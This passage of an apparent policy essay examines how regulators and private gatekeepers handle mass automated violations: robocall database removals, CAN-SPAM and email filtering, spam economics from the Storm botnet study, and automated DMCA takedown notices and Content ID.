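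Neither this authentication nor the register of phone companies covers text messages. Americans reported losing more than $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, and those scammers most often made contact by automated text. Automated texts surged after 2021, while signing was spreading among phone companies. Scammers may have moved to texts because it had become harder to get calls through, but the timing doesn't prove it.

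### Striking companies off the register

The register, the Robocall Mitigation Database, opened in 2021, and the FCC has gradually extended it to every company that carries American calls. Each must say who it is, whether it signs calls, and what it does to keep illegal calls off its network. A company may accept calls directly from another company only if that company is in the database.

Removal is therefore a penalty that other phone companies carry out. The FCC doesn't have to find a bank account or wait for the Justice Department to sue, as it does with unpaid fines. The penalty also works against a company with no money, because a company that can't connect calls can't sell phone service.

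The FCC first used removal on a large scale in 2025. The previous December it had ordered 2,411 companies to correct deficient filings or explain why they should not be removed. On 6 August 2025 it removed 185 of them, all of which had appeared in at least one traceback, either for helping to carry a suspect call or for failing to respond. On 25 August it removed more than 1,200 others, and companies still listed had two business days to stop accepting their calls. The two rounds removed about 13.7% of all filings, according to TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025).

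In the second round, the FCC (2025) mainly faulted the 1,200 companies for failing to keep accurate filings, which breaches its rules but doesn't show that they carried illegal calls.

STI-GA (2026), the board that governs the signing system, reports that several companies corrected their filings and quickly returned to the database, while others may have let one filing lapse because they had another under an affiliate's name. The board also searched the December 2024 list for companies that held signing tokens and found only 52 candidates for removal. By the end of 2025, seven companies had lost their tokens after being removed from the database. That year, 99 lost them for not paying their fees, and 99 for not supplying the data used to calculate the fees.

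The database is now larger than it was before the removals. Based on TransNexus's percentage, it held roughly 10,000 filings in early August 2025. By July 2026 it held more than 11,000, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). Many of the new filers are probably legitimate, and in February 2026 the FCC reminded mobile resellers that they too must file. But the Industry Traceback Group has told the FCC that some groups of phone companies appear to be the same operation under different names. ACA International, which represents debt collectors, complained that sanctioned companies reappear as new ones. It is unclear how many of the companies removed in August 2025 came back that way.

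This is a worse form of the weakness Kraakman described, because a robocaller who runs out of willing phone companies can start one.

The removals may have helped keep robocalls down in the autumn of 2025, but something else started the decline. Americans received just under 3.8 billion robocalls in October 2025, nearly 24% fewer than a year earlier, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025). The decline began after a peak in April, months before the first removals. By April 2026 the total had risen again, though it was still well below the peak a year earlier.

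### The 2026 proposals

In 2026 the FCC issued three notices proposing to tighten the system. The first, adopted in April, concerns callers. Originating companies must already know their customers, but the FCC has never said exactly how. It now asks what information a new customer should have to provide, how companies should verify it, and how long they should keep it.

The second notice, from May, concerns upstream providers, the companies that hand calls to other phone companies. The current rule requires a phone company to take reasonable steps against upstream providers that send it "a high volume of illegal traffic". The FCC proposes to drop the words about volume and specify the checks a phone company must make. Before taking another company's calls, it would have to collect the owners' names and identity documents, the company's financial details and a real street address, and talk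 to at least one of the people in charge. It would also have to look for warning signs, such as stock photographs of supposed employees or a resemblance to a company it had already cut off. Once it accepted the calls, it would have to monitor them and refuse service if there was good reason to think they were illegal.

These checks might work because most bad traffic seems to come from a small number of carriers. ZipDX, a conference-calling company that campaigns against robocalls, told the FCC that 45 carriers accounted for 90% of the problem calls it analysed. That is few enough for the direct warnings that Kleiman recommended, and in August 2025, 51 attorneys general sent warning letters to 37 phone companies. But other companies may keep dealing with a known offender as long as it pays them. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, told the FCC that companies kept carrying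 scam calls from the provider SK Teleco after repeated tracebacks had pointed to it.

The May notice would also write the three attestation levels into FCC rules. According to an FCC summary, it would set out what a company must do before assigning each level and prohibit improper attestations. Companies could no longer accept unsigned calls over internet connections or deliberately route calls over links that lose signatures.

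In the third notice, from July, the FCC proposes stricter filing requirements for the database and new ways to find bad companies, remove them and keep them from returning.

The FCC has to consider the comments it receives and vote again before any of these notices can change a rule. It also proposes to wait at least 12 months after publishing the final upstream-provider rules before they take effect, so they could not bind anyone before the second half of 2027. A bill in Congress would make phone companies post a bond before they start business, which would give the government a sum to draw on when a company is judgment-proof.

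The usual objection to such rules is cost. The FCC expects the cost to be low for responsible companies, since many already make most of these checks, but it has asked for cost figures. It has also asked whether small companies need a simpler alternative, and would let them hire outside specialists.

Replacing old equipment is probably the greater expense for many small carriers. Even TNS, which sells the upgrades, says that these carriers face "a fundamentally different financial calculus" from large ones. Old equipment may also hurt their customers. If a clinic's phone company uses older links, the clinic's appointment reminders can arrive without a signature, which makes other phone companies more likely to label them as spam or block them.

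Companies could also cut off honest competitors, whether by mistake or on purpose. The FCC proposes a safe harbor that would protect a company from liability if it refused service on objectively reasonable grounds, even if it turned out to be wrong. A company that kept serving a bad provider could face penalties, which gives it a reason to cut off doubtful cases. A provider facing a cutoff would get five business days' notice, and the FCC suggests that companies can settle disputes among themselves. That may not help a small firm whose customers can't make calls during the dispute.

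The FCC must also decide how fast companies have to act. It asks whether they should have up to 30 days to assess evidence against an upstream provider and respond, while ZipDX suggests 72 hours if the provider hasn't resolved the problem. A month would give an honest provider time to explain itself, but a robocaller could make millions more calls in that time.

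## Email spam: the CAN-SPAM Act, filters and payment networks

Email had the same two problems as robocalls, cheap sending and hidden senders, years before the phone network did. Congress responded in 2003 with the CAN-SPAM Act, which most spammers ignored. Spam still makes up a large share of all email, but people now see little of it, mainly because mailbox providers learned to filter it on arrival.

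### Permission to write until told to stop

The Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Act, or CAN-SPAM, took effect in January 2004. It lets a company send advertising to anyone who has not asked it to stop. Each message must include accurate sender information, a physical address and a working way to opt out, and the sender has ten business days to act on an opt-out request. European Union rules adopted in 2002 generally require consent before the first message unless the recipient is already a customer.

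People who receive illegal spam cannot sue under the Act. Only federal agencies, state authorities and internet service providers can, as the FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) explains. The Act also overrides most state laws on commercial email, except rules against falsehood and deception. California had just passed a law that required consent and let recipients claim $1,000 per message, but the Act overrode most of it before it took effect.

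According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), supporters of the Act thought people disliked spam mainly because of the fraud. Opponents replied that people objected to unsolicited advertising in general, which the Act made legitimate as long as the sender followed the rules.

By the end of 2005, the FTC had brought about 20 cases under the Act, and the Justice Department, states and internet providers had brought more than 30 others. The FTC's largest penalty so far came in 2024, when the security camera company Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million, according to the FTC. The Record reported that the government accused Verkada of sending prospective customers more than 30 million emails over three years without a way to unsubscribe. The penalty comes to about ten cents per email. Experian, the credit-reporting company, paid $650,000 over marketing emails with no opt-out, according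 to Perkins Coie's *FTC Reaches $650,000 Settlement With Experian Over Unsolicited Emails*.

Both companies were easy to find and able to pay. As with robocalls, the law works best on businesses that have a reputation to protect, and the FTC found in 2005 that most legitimate marketers were following it. When the agency reviewed its detailed rules in *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Rule* (2019), eleven of the 92 comments it considered were very critical, and one commenter called the rules "an abject failure". The FTC kept them unchanged, reasoning that they helped consumers and cost businesses little.

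### Why there is no Do Not Email list

The Do Not Call Registry was popular, so Congress asked the FTC to plan an email version. The agency consulted three computer scientists, interviewed more than 80 people and demanded data from seven large internet providers. It concluded in *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) that a registry would not reduce spam and might increase it.

One reason was that the list would be valuable to spammers. A telemarketer can find working phone numbers by dialling them in sequence, but email addresses have no such order, and a spammer who guesses will send most of his messages to addresses that don't exist, which leads mail providers to block him. The FTC estimated that a registry of 300 million working addresses would be worth $3 million even at one cent each.

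Spammers could have used the registry to find real addresses even if the FTC had kept the list secret. Suppose a spammer submits a million possible addresses to the FTC, as an honest marketer would, to have the registered ones removed. If he gets 900,000 back, he can compare the two lists and learn that the missing 100,000 addresses are real. Several companies proposed storing the registry as hashes, scrambled codes that nobody can turn back into addresses. But the spammer could compute the code for every address he already had and make the same comparison.

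A list of whole domains, such as all addresses at one company, would have avoided this leak, since domain names are already public. It would still have depended on punishing violators, and the FTC could seldom find them because spammers forged the sender information and sent their mail through other people's infected computers.

The report describes in unusual detail how much work it took to find spammers. In 2003 one large provider collected more than 45 million spam messages in accounts it had set up as traps. It could link only 2.6 million, or about 6%, to anyone. These came from 271 parties, and the provider learned enough about 91 of them to sue or send a warning letter. That took about 12,100 hours, or 133 for each of the 91, before any litigation began. At that rate, the hypothetical consumer office with 6,000 staff hours a year could identify about 45 spammers a year if it did nothing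 else.

The FTC therefore wanted email authentication first, a way to check that a message comes from the domain in its sender address. It proposed to reconsider a registry only if spam remained a serious problem after that, and it has never created a registry. Edward Felten, one of the three scientists, wrote on the blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) that a registry would also have raised costs for legitimate senders.

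The FTC attributed the success of Do Not Call partly to the billing records that let investigators trace a phone call. It also noted that only the most sophisticated telemarketers could fake a caller ID without their phone company's help. Internet calling later removed much of this traceability, which led to STIR/SHAKEN.

### Twenty-eight sales

For years, nobody outside the spam business knew how many people bought the products it advertised. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured this in *Spamalytics* by infiltrating a spam operation called Storm.

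Storm was a botnet, a network of infected computers that its operators controlled remotely. Some of the infected machines sent the spam, and others, called proxies, relayed messages between those machines and the operators' servers. The researchers infected eight of their own machines, which became proxies. When instructions for a pharmacy campaign passed through, the researchers' software replaced the links in the spam with links to a harmless copy of the pharmacy's website. Storm would have sent the same people spam anyway, but the change let the researchers count how many of them clicked.

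The copy let visitors fill a shopping cart but showed an error message when they tried to pay. The researchers counted each attempt as a sale, though they couldn't know whether the visitor would have completed the purchase. The campaign ran for 26 days in the spring of 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | all |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | about 1 in 4 |
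| Visits to the website | 10,522 | about 1 in 33,000 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | about 1 in 12.4 million |

The 28 orders, all but one for male-enhancement products, came to $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that they saw about 1.5% of Storm's activity, so the whole campaign would have brought in roughly $3.5 million a year if it had run continuously. They warned that this estimate rested on 28 sales from one campaign, and they cautioned against applying their conversion rate to other kinds of spam.

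The figures imply revenue of about $7.86 per million messages. Postal advertising cost at least $250 per thousand letters at the time, so the same campaign by post would have cost about $87 million to earn $2,732. Paying market rates to send the spam would also have lost money, because criminals who rented out their sending capacity charged a little under $80 per million messages, about twenty times what a spammer would have kept after giving the pharmacy its half. The researchers concluded that Storm's operators were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves, and so paid only to develop and maintain the botnet.

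If the operators kept half of the $3.5 million, they would earn $1.75 million a year before other expenses. A fine as large as Verkada's would outweigh that only if they had at least a 59% chance of paying it each year. At a 1% chance, the expected penalty would be $29,500 a year, and the fine would have to exceed $175 million to deter them. Operators who hide abroad may face an even lower chance, and few of them could pay such a fine.

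A tiny cost on every message would have done much more. At a thousandth of a cent each, a million messages would have cost $10, more than they earned. In its 2004 report, the FTC considered making senders pay, but it saw unresolved questions about who would pay whom and thought the change would need a deeper redesign of email than authentication would.

### Sent and delivered

Filters reduce a spammer's income by keeping messages from people who might buy, but they can also lead him to send more. If a better filter halves his sales per million messages, he can try to make up the loss by sending two million, because sending costs so little. Kanich and colleagues describe this pattern as part of the history of spam, which had reached an estimated 120 billion messages a day by 2008.

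The amount of spam sent is a poor guide to how much people receive. America Online told the FTC that its members received 75% less spam in 2004 than in 2003. By another company's count, spam was still 67% of the email passing through its system in 2005 (Internet News, 2005). An FTC official said it was hard to divide the credit for the improvement between technology and the law, but the agency's report attributed the fall in spam reaching inboxes to better technology.

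Far more spam is still sent than reaches inboxes. The security company Kaspersky classed about 47% of the world's email in 2024 as spam, while Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Google's figure is a claim about its own product, but the Storm experiment found something similar. The researchers included their own test accounts among the targets, and about seven pharmacy messages in 100,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, about two at Yahoo and none at Hotmail.

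Content filters check the text and links in a message. Alongside them, shared blocklists record the internet addresses of machines that have recently sent spam, so that many networks can refuse a machine that one has caught. Of the 40,864 Storm machines whose delivery reports the researchers saw, 81% appeared on one widely used blocklist. Most of these were listed before they received their instructions, and those listed later were typically added within an hour and a half.

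Blocklists punish a machine, though, and a botnet has many machines. Authentication instead lets a mailbox provider judge the domain that a message claims to come from. It now has three main parts:

- SPF is a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain.
- DKIM is a digital signature that shows a domain took responsibility for a message and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way.
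- DMARC checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and tells the receiver what the domain's owner wants done with mail that fails.

A spammer can register a domain and set up all three correctly, but providers can then recognise and block that domain. The spammer has to keep buying new domains, which have no record of good behaviour.

For a long time many legitimate senders didn't authenticate their mail, so providers could not safely reject unauthenticated messages. Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate in February 2024. Anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts must now use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Marketing messages need a one-click unsubscribe link, and the sender must act on requests within two days. Google also requires senders to keep the share of messages that recipients report as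 spam below 0.3%. Yahoo has similar rules but gives no number for what counts as bulk. Microsoft followed in May 2025 with authentication requirements for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer mailboxes, including Outlook.com and Hotmail.

These rules are stricter than CAN-SPAM, which allows ten business days for an opt-out and sets no limit on complaints. They also give recipients some of the power that Congress withheld. Reporting spam takes one click and requires no investigation, and a complaint rate of 0.3% can stop a sender's mail from arriving. Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. The drop shows that senders complied, but not how much spam disappeared, since authenticated mail can be spam too.

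### Cutting off the host and the bank

Spammers also depend on companies that can cut them off, such as hosting companies and banks. McColo, a hosting company in California, housed the control servers of several large botnets. In November 2008 the journalist Brian Krebs, then at the Washington Post, presented evidence about McColo to the firms that connected it to the internet. Two of them disconnected it, and the world's spam fell by about two-thirds almost overnight.

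Disconnecting McColo left the computers in the botnets infected, and they only needed new instructions. A few days later McColo briefly got back online through another carrier, which gave the operators of one botnet time to move it to servers elsewhere. According to Google, spam was back at its earlier volume by the second half of March 2009, about four months after the disconnection.

Banks were harder to replace. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) studied three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases from the sites it advertised to see which companies the business relied on at each step. They found that a few banks processed the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, copied luxury goods and software. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) puts the number at three, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis.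 The Azerbaijani bank handled over 60% of the researchers' purchases.

A spammer can register a new domain in minutes, but he needs a bank to accept him as a customer. Virus Bulletin noted that spammers rarely changed banks because of the cost. According to Discover's *How to Stop Spammers*, the researchers suggested that card networks could refuse payments to known spammers' accounts, as they already did with some online gambling. Discover also raised a civil liberties concern, since a private company would decide which purchases people could make.

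Brand owners soon tried a version of this. Damon McCoy and several of the same researchers studied the results in *Priceless* (2012). An investigator bought a counterfeit product, and the card payment revealed which bank had processed it. The brand owner then complained to Visa or Mastercard, whose rules forbid such sales, and the network pressed the bank to close the merchant's account. Where brand owners kept complaining, sellers lost accounts faster than they could easily replace them, and some gave up. Others screened their customers to keep investigators out. Occasional complaints had much less effect.

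This is Kraakman's gatekeeper strategy under good conditions, because there are few gatekeepers and getting around them is slow and costly. It also avoids the hardest step in the FTC's cases, which is identifying the spammer. But it works only on spam that sells something by card. It doesn't stop emails that spread malware or steal passwords, and fraudsters can ask for cryptocurrency or gift cards instead. Some payment companies also ignore the rules. In May 2026 a federal court ordered a payment processor and its executives to pay $6.5 million for breaching a 2015 order, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026). They had processed payments for high-risk merchants and helped clients evade fraud monitoring.

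### Spam written by AI

Barracuda, an email security company, and researchers at Columbia University examined unwanted email that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They estimated that by the end of that period, 51% of the spam was generated by AI. The share was only 14% for business email compromise, in which an attacker poses as, for example, a manager who needs an urgent payment.

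Any such estimate depends on software that detects machine-written text, which can misclassify messages. The sample also includes only messages that Barracuda caught, so it cannot show how many AI-written ones got through.

Filters can probably cope with mass-produced spam. Varying the wording is an old trick. The Storm botnet's software already made every message different to defeat filters that looked for repeated text, and the large providers still stopped nearly all of them. Blocklists, authentication and complaint rates don't depend on who wrote the message, so they can help filters catch even a fluent email if it comes from a bad domain.

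Cheaper text saves a spammer little, because writing was never a large part of his costs. The greater worry is that more persuasive text could raise his sales. On the Storm figures, if personalised messages made people twenty times as likely to buy, even a spammer who rented his sending capacity at the market price would roughly cover his costs, but a gain of that size is speculative. In a 2024 experiment with 101 people, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues found that 54% clicked a link in phishing emails that AI had researched and written for them individually, the same share as for emails written by human experts. Only 12% clicked a link in ordinary phishing emails. The experiment used small numbers of targeted messages, which may also be harder for a filter to recognise than a campaign that reaches millions.

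### No court for blocked mail

Filters make mistakes, and a few companies now make most of the filtering decisions. CAN-SPAM leaves mail providers free to set their own policies on what to carry, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects them when they block, in good faith, material they consider objectionable.

The Republican National Committee tested this protection in 2022, when it sued Google for sending its fundraising emails to spam folders. Researchers at North Carolina State University had found that during the 2020 campaign Gmail marked considerably more emails from right-wing candidates as spam than from left-wing ones, while Outlook and Yahoo marked more from left-wing candidates. The difference may not have been deliberate, since filters respond to how campaigns send mail and how recipients react to it. A federal judge dismissed the committee's complaint in 2023,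 relying largely on Section 230.

Suing a blocklist is no more promising. The marketing company e360 Insight won $11.7 million from Spamhaus, which runs some of the best-known lists, after Spamhaus stopped defending the case. By 2011 the courts had reduced the award to three dollars.

Providers have a good reason to say little about how they filter. When the FTC demanded information for its reports, they asked it to keep their methods confidential so that spammers would not learn them. But this secrecy also makes it hard for honest senders to find out why their email was filtered. A plumber whose invoices start landing in spam folders may notice only when his customers don't pay, whereas a phone company facing a cutoff would get notice under the FCC's proposals.

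## Copyright takedown notices sent by machine

Email providers chose to become gatekeepers, and a sender they block has almost no legal remedy. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 deliberately gave online companies a similar role, but it also gave people whose material is removed a right to reply. Under its notice-and-takedown procedure, a platform removes material after receiving a notice that it is unlawful. The procedure suits notices that people write and read. Google's search engine now receives notices about hundreds of millions of web addresses a month, mostly from software.

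### The bargain of 1998

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes the DMCA as a compromise between copyright owners, who feared that easy digital copying would cause widespread infringement, and internet companies, which feared lawsuits over what their users did. Section 512 gives companies that follow certain steps a safe harbor from damages for their users' infringement. That protection is valuable because, even without proof of actual loss, courts can award $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful.

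Suppose a photographer finds her picture of a lighthouse on a stranger's travel blog. She sends the company that hosts the blog a signed notice that identifies the photograph and gives the address of the copy and her contact details. She must state that she believes in good faith that neither she nor the law allows the use. She must also state, under penalty of perjury, that she owns the copyright or acts for the owner. To keep its safe harbor, the host must promptly remove the picture.

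The blogger can answer with a counter-notice. In it, he states under penalty of perjury that he believes the removal was a mistake, gives his name and address, and agrees that a federal court may hear the dispute. The host forwards the counter-notice to the photographer and restores the picture after 10 to 14 business days, unless she has sued him by then. The host also needs a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". It doesn't have to search for infringing copies itself or decide who is right.

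Most disputes therefore never reach a court, but the process still deals with copies one by one, and much of it depends on a person reading each notice. A use can be legal under fair use, the doctrine that lets people copy parts of a work for purposes such as criticism or teaching. The photographer can see whether the blog is reviewing her work, but a program that searches for matching titles cannot. An employee of the host might notice that she has given the wrong address. The blogger has to understand a legal document and dare to answer it. The repeat-infringer policy also depends on notices being accurate enough to count against someone.

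The host also has little reason to check a notice. If it leaves an infringing copy up, it may face an expensive lawsuit, but removing a lawful picture costs it almost nothing.

### When the notice is false

In the spring of 2026 the trade publication Press Gazette reported on a company that buys news websites and fills them with gambling links. Within days the article vanished from Google's search results, according to Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026). A sender called "US Hub" had filed a notice claiming that the article copied one in The Verge word for word. Anyone who opened both could have seen that they were entirely different. Google also removed another site's follow-up report. The removals didn't last long, but nobody has established who sent the notices.

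Section 512(f) lets victims of false notices claim damages and legal fees, but only from a sender who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that something is infringing. The leading case shows how little this deters false notices. In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. A Universal Music employee checking YouTube for Prince's songs decided the video should come down, and Universal sent a notice. YouTube restored the video about six weeks later, after Lenz objected.

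In *Lenz v. Universal* (2015), a federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice, but an owner who honestly and wrongly concludes that a use is unlawful is not liable. The court first suggested that software might be able to assess fair use, then deleted that passage when it amended its opinion in 2016. The parties settled in 2018, 11 years after Lenz posted the disputed video.

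False notices are violations too, and section 512(f) leaves victims to pursue them one at a time. A victim has to find the sender, prove what the sender knew, and pay a lawyer, often over a small loss. Automation makes the proof harder, because a company whose software sends notices that no one has read knows less about each one. The victim may have to show that the company deliberately avoided learning that the notice was false.

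### From one request every six days to 21 billion addresses

In 2008 Google received about one copyright removal request every six days, according to Search Engine Watch's *Google DMCA Removal Requests Hit High of 7.8M per Week*. By August 2014 copyright owners were reporting 7.8 million web addresses in one week. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one request can list thousands of addresses, but the growth is still very large.

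The weekly volume later passed 20 million, or more than a billion a year, then fell to a few hundred million a year. TorrentFreak (2022), a news site about piracy and copyright, attributes the decline partly to Google's decision to rank pirate sites lower, which made infringing copies harder to find through search. Book publishers later drove a new surge. The latest total comes from *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* (Van der Sar), which used Google's raw data because the company's public counter had stopped in May 2026.

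| Date | Addresses reported to Google Search since records began |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | 5.75 billion |
| November 2024 | 10 billion |
| September 2025 | 14.5 billion |
| 28 November 2026 | 21.3 billion |

A few senders account for much of the volume. Link-Busters, a company that works for major book publishers, reported more than 3.2 billion of the roughly 5 billion addresses reported to Google in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. In early October 2026, its output fell from about ten million addresses a day to a few thousand, for unknown reasons, and recovered only partly. Google's monthly total dropped by more than a quarter. The total is a poor measure of piracy because it can change sharply when one company's software stops.

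### Bots that send and bots that answer

A takedown bot typically searches suspected pirate sites for the titles in a client's catalogue, collects the addresses of apparent copies and submits them in batches. Some bots also report pages that Google hasn't found yet, and Google accepts these notices and blocks the pages in advance. Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, reported 130 million addresses in November 2026, and most of the addresses it has reported since May were not in Google's index.

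Google receives too many takedown notices for its staff to read most of them, though it says that its teams carefully review each valid one. From May to September 2026, senders reported about 550 million addresses a month. At one minute per address, checking them all would take some 57,000 people working 160 hours a month. According to TorrentFreak, an algorithm probably approves removals unless something is clearly wrong.

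In 2025 Google removed about 54% of the web addresses reported to it. Another 35% were not in its index, 8% were duplicates, and it took no action on 3%. Google is good at spotting mistakes about well-known sites. Senders had reported WhiteHouse.gov 27 times by late 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Asked to Remove 10 Billion “Pirate” Search Results*, and Google refused every time. It may be less likely to catch mistakes about small sites without a reputation.

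Other search engines may check less. Microsoft accepted 99.71% of the 255 million addresses that senders asked it to remove from Bing in the first half of 2026. That figure covers only requests that met the formal requirements, so it isn't directly comparable with Google's.

Removing a page from search results makes it harder to find but leaves it online, and its operator can move it to another domain. In 2026 senders reported about 84 million addresses at each of three domains belonging to Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirated books. Google removed at least 90% of them at each domain. Because the numbers are nearly equal, senders probably had to report much the same collection three times.

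### What researchers found when they read the notices

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) is the most thorough study of these notices, but it is ten years old. It combined interviews with a manual review of two samples of notices.

For the first of their three studies, they surveyed and interviewed about three dozen online services and senders of notices, in confidence. The services fell into three groups:

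- "DMCA Classic" services received few notices, and people still reviewed them.
- "DMCA Auto" services received huge numbers of machine-made notices and had automated much of their own processing.
- "DMCA Plus" services went beyond the law. Some filtered uploads or used hash matching, which detects copies of a known file by comparing short digital fingerprints. Others let chosen copyright owners remove material directly.

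Most of the participating services were in the Classic group. Urban and colleagues say this may be surprising, given the amount of infringement online. Many of these services feared that a flood of notices would force them to buy systems they couldn't afford.

The interviews also revealed a feedback loop in which copyright owners automated their searches, large services automated their responses, and each side's automation encouraged more by the other. Auto services tended to become Plus services as they tried to cope. In Kleiman's enforcement swamping, violations overwhelm the enforcer, whereas here complaints overwhelm the company that has to judge them, and it copes by judging fewer of them individually.

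In the second study, the researchers and a team of graduate law students read a random sample from more than 108 million requests. Companies had submitted the requests to Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices, over six months. Every request in the sample appeared to be automated, and nearly 30% were of questionable validity.

About 4% of requests pointed to material that didn't match the work it was supposed to copy, which can happen when two films share a title. If the sample was representative, senders made 4.5 million such errors in six months. Another 15% of requests may not have identified the work or the copy clearly enough. About 7% raised a question of fair use. Some bots were still reporting websites that had shut down.

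A court might reject many of the possible fair use defences, and a notice about a dead website harms nobody, so the 30% is not an error rate. The mismatches are more clearly mistakes, and even a 4% rate matters when so many notices are sent.

The third study sampled requests to Google's image search, most of which came from individuals and small businesses. These requests were worse than the automated ones, and 70% raised serious questions. One person had sent 53% of the requests, and the researchers thought all of those were probably invalid. That implies that about 36% of the rest were questionable, still a higher share than in the automated sample. Some concerned things copyright doesn't cover, and one in nine raised a fair use question. Requiring a person to write every notice would therefore not make them all accurate.

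The samples consist mostly or entirely of notices to Google, and more than two-thirds of the requests in the second study concerned sites for finding torrents and other files, where piracy is common. Error rates might be quite different at a small discussion forum, where a takedown deletes the post itself instead of a link to it. The first study covers such services, but it relies on what people told the researchers. Google also helped pay for the work, although the researchers say it had no input on the methods and didn't review the results before publication.

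Automated notices may also have become more accurate. According to TorrentFreak, Link-Busters has a good record because it concentrates on a limited set of pirate sites. Later research has looked beyond search, but often at another Google service. In *Playing with machines*, for instance, Gray and Suzor (2020) used machine learning to study copyright enforcement across 76.7 million YouTube videos.

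### Content ID, a private replacement

YouTube built its own system, Content ID, which takes effect before anyone sends a notice. A record company gives YouTube a reference copy of a song. YouTube's software reduces the song to a fingerprint and compares every upload with its collection of fingerprints. If it finds a match, it places a claim on the video and, depending on what the company chose in advance, blocks the video, tracks who watches it, or pays the company from the video's advertising revenue.

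Copyright owners chose to make money from the matched video in over 90% of Content ID claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. By the end of 2024 they had earned more than $12 billion this way. Under section 512, a copyright owner can only have the copy removed, whereas Content ID lets the owner profit from it.

An uploader who disagrees can dispute the claim. The owner must respond within 30 days or the claim lapses. If the owner rejects the dispute, the uploader can usually appeal. The owner must then drop the claim or send a formal removal request, which the uploader can answer with a counter-notice. YouTube then restores the video unless the owner sues, though very few claims get this far.

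| Stage in 2025 | Number | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 | all |
| Disputes by uploaders | 12,840,608 | about 1 in 195 |
| Cases in which the owner had to sue or give up | 10,698 | about 1 in 234,000 |
| Lawsuits | fewer than 107 | fewer than 1 in 23 million |

Content ID can handle this volume because people examine only contested claims. That works well if uploaders usually contest wrong claims, but the figures can't show whether they do. Uploaders won 67% of their disputes, so at least 8.7 million claims did not hold up. This is only 0.35% of all claims, but many uploaders may not have bothered to dispute a claim that cost them a few cents of advertising revenue. Others may have feared a formal removal request, which can lead to a strike against their channel. Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, a 2021 essay on a copyright blog, argued from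 similar figures that YouTube was blocking lawful videos.

Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested the system directly in *Out of Tune?* by uploading several thousand videos in private mode. They found that the matching technology was advanced, and focused on the institutional arrangements around it. A fingerprint can show that a video contains a certain recording, but not who owns the recording, whether the copyright has expired or whether the use is fair.

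YouTube limits the damage from false claims by restricting access to Content ID. Only 7,626 copyright owners could use it in 2025, and the 4,454 who did accounted for more than 99% of all copyright actions on the site. YouTube reviews their access regularly and can withdraw it. Anyone can request a removal through the ordinary web form, and YouTube's reviewers thought more than 6% of those requests came from people falsely claiming to own a copyright. The rate of attempted abuse through the form was over ten times that of YouTube's other removal tools.

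The restriction also leaves many small creators without direct access to the most powerful tool. The digital rights group EFF warns that requiring such filters by law would entrench YouTube, because no competitor could afford to build a similar system and pay copyright owners as YouTube does.

### Trusted senders and the European rules

Limiting access to Content ID is one way to treat senders according to their record. Some of the services that Urban and colleagues studied had "trusted sender" programmes, which gave reliable senders faster or more direct removal. In the United States, each company sets its own rules for this.

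The European Union put similar ideas into law in the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. The Act covers all kinds of illegal content, including copyright infringement. National regulators can name an organisation a trusted flagger if it has shown expertise, independence from platforms and accuracy. Platforms must then give its notices priority. Trusted flaggers must publish yearly reports, and the regulator can withdraw the status from a flagger that sends too many poor notices.

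The Act also requires platforms to warn anyone who frequently submits clearly unfounded notices, and then to stop processing that sender's notices for a reasonable period. Under section 512(f), a victim has to prove in court that a particular notice was a knowing lie, whereas a European platform can judge a sender by its whole record. One suspension can therefore block thousands of false notices from a bot. Suspension works poorly, however, against a sender who can come back under a new name, as "US Hub" presumably could.

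A platform that removes a post must give the poster a statement of reasons and six months to complain free of charge. Software alone may not decide the complaint. If the platform rejects it, the poster can go to a certified dispute body, though that body's decision doesn't bind either side. This process is less daunting than a counter-notice, which requires an American uploader to accept the risk of a federal lawsuit.

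Small companies are exempt from most of these duties. The notice rules apply to companies that store content, and the Act leaves open whether a search engine counts as one. The Act may therefore do little about notices sent to search engines, which make up the largest share of automated notices.

### Cox v. Sony

American copyright owners also sent automated notices to internet service providers. A provider can't delete a song from a subscriber's computer, but it can warn the subscriber or cut off their connection.

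Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor, whose software looked for people sharing songs and recorded the internet address of each connection. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent 163,148 notices to Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) that the copyright owners wanted Cox's help because infringement was so widespread that pursuing each infringer "does little to stem the tide".

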